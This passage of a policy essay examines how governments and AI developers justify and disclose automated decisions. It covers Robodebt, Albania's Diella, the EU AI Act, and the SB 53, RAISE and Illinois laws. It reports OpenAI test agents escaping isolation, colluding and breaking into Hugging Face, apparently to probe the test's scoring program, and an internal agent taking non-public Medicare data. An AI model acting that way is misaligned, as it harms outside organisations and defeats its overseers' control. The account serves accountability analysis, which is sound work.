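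A register entry also doesn't show whether a system works properly. In 2022 the same court audited nine government algorithms and found that six failed basic requirements, such as proper checks for bias or control over an outside supplier. An agency describing its own system would be unlikely to report such failures, and might not know about them.

France goes further and restricts which systems the state may use. A 2016 law requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, and requires larger bodies to publish the main rules their algorithms apply. In 2018, the Constitutional Council accepted Parliament's plan to let public bodies fully automate more decisions, but set conditions. The public body must control the algorithm and how it changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case.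 An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval cannot therefore be the sole basis for a decision about an individual. The same applies if disclosing how an algorithm works would reveal certain state secrets, such as matters of defence or public security.

The ruling does not ban machine learning. Officials can train a model, test it, freeze it and approve each new version, because the model then doesn't change its rules by itself. A public body that uses a frozen language model could still fail its duty to explain in detail, since nobody may be able to say how the model reached a particular answer. It might try to avoid the ruling by having an employee confirm each result, but the SCHUFA judgment later made this harder under EU law. The French rule would not cover Dessa's ration, because that is not a decision about an individual. Its principle could still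 apply, namely that an operator may not let a system decide alone if it cannot explain that system well enough to meet its duty.

### An unlawful rule in Australia

Robodebt shows that a register entry needs more than a description of the program. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used this automated scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. It took each person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it equally among 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming benefits.

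Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, or 26,000 dollars in total. She then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The averaging rule spread her earnings over the whole year:

26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight

The scheme would therefore treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight she was out of work, and the government would demand money back. She could avoid this by producing payslips, sometimes from several years earlier. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so an average alone could not prove a debt.

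In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the government went ahead and didn't publish the advice. By early 2017, journalists, campaigners and the ombudsman had publicly described the averaging rule. Some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that debts based on averaging were unlawful, but the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The government could have appealed those rulings to a level where decisions were published, but it didn't.

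In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. The next year it promised to refund 721 million Australian dollars on about 470,000 debts. The 2014 advice became public through later investigations, including a royal commission whose 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Publishing the rule was not enough to stop Robodebt. For almost three years before the scheme ended, people could find out how it calculated debts, but they had no official statement of why the calculation was lawful. If officials had been required to cite a provision authorising averaging before they sent the first letter, they would have had to confront the gap in the law. They might still have gone ahead by citing a provision that didn't support them, but any welfare lawyer could then have checked it. Requiring governments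 to publish all their internal legal advice would be harder to defend, because lawyers might stop putting doubts in writing.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella to parliament as minister for public procurement. Diella had begun that year as a virtual assistant helping people obtain documents on a government website. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* recounts that Rama described the new minister as transparent and incorruptible, and stressed that it had no personal interests. He also promised that Diella would manage and award every public tender, and that tenders would be completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The government gave no details of how humans would supervise the system or prevent anyone from manipulating it.

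Diella looks like the nearest thing yet to an AI system with formal public authority, but the government promised much more than it put into practice. MIR Online notes that the government did not intend to leave procurement entirely to Diella. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to an undated Media and Information Agency announcement, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. That suggests AI was not yet part of the process when she spoke.

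By mid-November 2026, Diella was serving at least as a spokesperson. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports a video message in which Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement that the government says will increase transparency. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to join Diella in the new system. There appears to be no public record of Diella awarding a contract, and therefore no published reasons to assess. Its selection criteria and code don't appear to be public either.

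If Diella does start to award contracts, it could be held to the standard in EU procurement law, since Albania wants to join the EU. That law entitles losing bidders to learn why they lost and what advantages the winning bid had. A construction company that lost a road contract could then ask whether Diella scored its price correctly, as it could with a human official.

The company would also need to know who can change the scoring, because the people who write the program's instructions might have personal ties to bidders, even though the program has none. The agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to the headline of 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays the work of an international network of investigative journalists. The investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing or show that anyone tampered with Diella, but bidders can't rule out tampering unless an outside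 auditor can inspect the system's instructions and the log of who changed them.

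## Disclosure duties on AI developers

A government that builds a system like Diella on a commercial language model can publish the instructions it gave the model, but it probably can't say how the developer trained or tested the model. Lawmakers in the EU and three American states have begun to make developers disclose this. The strictest duties cover only the few companies that build the most capable models, and much of the information goes only to officials.

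### What Brussels receives and what everyone can read

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 53 covers such models in general, and Article 55 adds duties for those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

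Many of the details are in a Code of Practice that developers may choose to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| What the developer produces | Source of the duty | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training and testing | Article 53 | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask |
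| A guide to what the model can and can't do | Article 53 | Businesses that build the model into their own products |
| A summary of the training content | Article 53 | The public |
| Reports of serious incidents | Article 55 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| A safety framework, and a report on each model's risks | Code of Practice | The AI Office, with a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks |

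The report that the Code requires on each model is close to a public justification, but it is not given to the public. In it, the developer must explain in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, under what conditions that argument would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. The report covers the developer's decision to release the model, not decisions the model later makes for a bank or a grid operator.

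Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Developers must also mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them, although those with older systems got a few extra months to comply. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same goes for AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

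The justification of Dessa's ration would be a text of that kind. If the language model wrote it, it would need a label unless an official reviewed it before it went online and took responsibility for it. A label might make Dessans read more warily, but it wouldn't help them tell whether the reasons are true.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and served as the template for New York and Illinois. It covers "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That is ten times the European threshold, so a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ would fall under Article 55 but not SB 53.

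All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

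SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

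New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the revision adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the highest fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. But Pozza, Scott and White point out that New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers must also tell the state's Department of Financial Services who they are and, if they are closely held, who owns them.

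Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of these developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Mostly from January 2027 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
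| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) is the source for the Illinois deadlines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the Illinois rules on frameworks, like those on audits, don't start until 2028.

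According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer hires the auditor who checks whether it has complied. The factory owners in Gujarat also hired their own auditors before the experiment there changed the arrangement, and those auditors often reported falsely. A compliance audit also can't make up for weak promises. If a developer's framework promises one test of whether a model can attack power grids, the developer passes by running one, even if a careful company would have run ten. The audits won't be entirely private, though, since LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on what auditors may see and on publishing the results.

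An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down a model in an emergency, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. The final law doesn't require this. Another change, listed in an analysis for the California Legislature, matters more for the events of 2026. It removed a requirement that developers publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally. Developers instead send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential.

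### How to black out a paragraph

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish. Suppose a company tests a new model on a simulated attack on a power grid, and the model completes 14 of the 20 stages. The company's draft report gives this result and names the stages. It could redact the passage as follows:

1. It picks a ground. The law accepts trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, and compliance with other laws. Here the company would choose public safety.
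2. It decides how much it needs to hide. A redaction has to be "necessary", so the company can probably hide which stages the model completed but not the fact that it ran the test. No official has to approve the choice.
3. It describes in the published report what kind of information is missing and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows. It might write that it has withheld the detailed results of one infrastructure test because they could guide an attacker.
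4. It keeps the full text for five years. It doesn't have to send the state a copy.

The third step is useful because readers can see that something is missing and can question the reason. However, the rule sets no time limit on redactions. If grid operators fix the weakness a year later, the company can keep the passage redacted, and after five years it may destroy the original.

A developer can also avoid redaction because the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments. The company could write that it "tested the model's cyber capabilities and found the risk acceptable". It would then have no redaction to justify, and readers would have no sign of any worrying result left out of the summary. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

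A company's own staff are best placed to notice an improper redaction. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, the only official who can sue to fine the company. The legislature removed contractors from this protection, which could leave some outside testers unprotected.

### Rules and inspectors that companies chose

None of the three state laws requires developers to publish how they want their models to behave, but OpenAI and Anthropic do so voluntarily. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the company's own rules priority, followed by instructions from the business that builds on the model, then the user's. By default, the model should treat text it finds in files and emails as information, not as instructions.

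That rule could help Dessa. If an auditor reruns the model without the Arvian minister's email and the large cut mostly disappears, the model may have treated the email as an order. Dessans could then argue that the model broke its developer's published rules, and not only that the result was unfair.

Anthropic rewrote its constitution in January 2026 to give reasons for many of its principles. It is one of the fuller public justifications any developer has offered for how its models should behave, although Abiri's objection to a private company choosing the principles still applies. Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies admit that the models don't always do so. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-purpose public models, so it may not describe a specialised model.

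In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could see the paragraphs that companies black out and the tests they leave out of their summaries. The public would benefit much less if the evaluators needed the company's permission to publish their findings.

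Later that month President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

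In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out, and it published a technical report on 26 August.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own findings the same day, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR also gave the public an outsider's judgement of why they had done it, which OpenAI couldn't provide about itself. In METR's view, the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the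 test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. The motive is harder to establish than the numbers, partly because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. The law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported harm on that scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's test concerned hacking other systems, so the exclusion might not apply. But OpenAI could argue that the agents ignored its controls without deceiving anyone, or that the catastrophic risk was no higher than before.

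If the fourth definition did apply, OpenAI had to tell the Office of Emergency Services by 4 August, 15 days after 20 July. The public couldn't check whether it did, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and combined form.

The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. It is debatable whether this covers agents in a company's own tests, and such a report wouldn't be public. So the published account of the attack resulted more from Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's choice to involve METR than from any disclosure law.

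### Eighty-three days in Australia

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent had obtained non-public data from a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages:

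| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent obtains the data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff have recorded the incident after searching old records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the weakness |
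| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| Late September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it |
| 23 November | A minister gives parliament the correspondence, at a senator's request |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

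OpenAI probably had no specific duty to report the incident as an AI safety matter. OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing that they could decide whether to notify authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The United States has no general system for reporting dangerous AI behaviour either, according to the same article. SB 53 would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth definition describes, and nothing in the published account suggests that.

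Even a stricter reading of SB 53 would have done little for Australia. If the 15-day reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent its email. But the report would have gone to California's emergency office. The law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the victim. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, but that law wasn't in force.

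Each of these deadlines also starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took almost two months to find this one, and it was searching for such cases only because of Hugging Face. A company that searches less has less to report, so a reporting duty needs to be paired with a duty to keep and review records. Such reviews are expensive. By October, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations worldwide and said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on one review, which is about half of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

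The Australian government ordered a rapid review and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* quotes Albanese as saying that these "include mandatory AI company reporting". Under the recommendation, however, the government need only "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) confirms that the review created no new duty and set no start date.

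On the day it released the recommendations, the government also promised a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". It plans to bring national AI standards to parliament in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the government has not released the full review, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The incident caused an outcry mainly because a company had kept it from the public, and the public still can't read the full official findings.

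### A fully compliant developer in Dessa

Even if all of these laws applied in the four countries and the company behind the rationing model obeyed them, Dessans still couldn't find out why Dessa lost 60 per cent of its power. They could read a summary of the model's training data, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks, and perhaps an audit confirming that the company had followed the plan.

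SB 53 requires developers to justify only their own conduct, when they change their framework or redact a document. Its definition of an incident is also narrow. If a hundred Dessans died of cold because the model had minimised lost output, as officials told it to, their deaths would probably not count as an incident, because the model would not have attacked anything, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is wider and can include deaths that a system causes indirectly, but a report of those deaths still wouldn't have to include a justification for the ration. Article 86 does cover the reasons for a decision, within the limits already described, but it puts the duty on whoever uses the system.

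The developer's disclosures could still help the operator justify the ration. If the developer warns, in the guide that Article 53 requires, that the model forecasts badly in extreme cold, the operator can't honestly present a forecast for a freezing night as reliable. But the operator has to pass that warning on to Dessans, because the developer owes the guide to businesses, not to them.

METR's work on Hugging Face came closest to explaining what an AI system had decided, and it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A law could make such investigations compulsory after any serious incident. The developer would have to preserve its records and open them to an investigator it hadn't chosen. The investigator would not need the company's permission to publish an account of why the system acted as it did.
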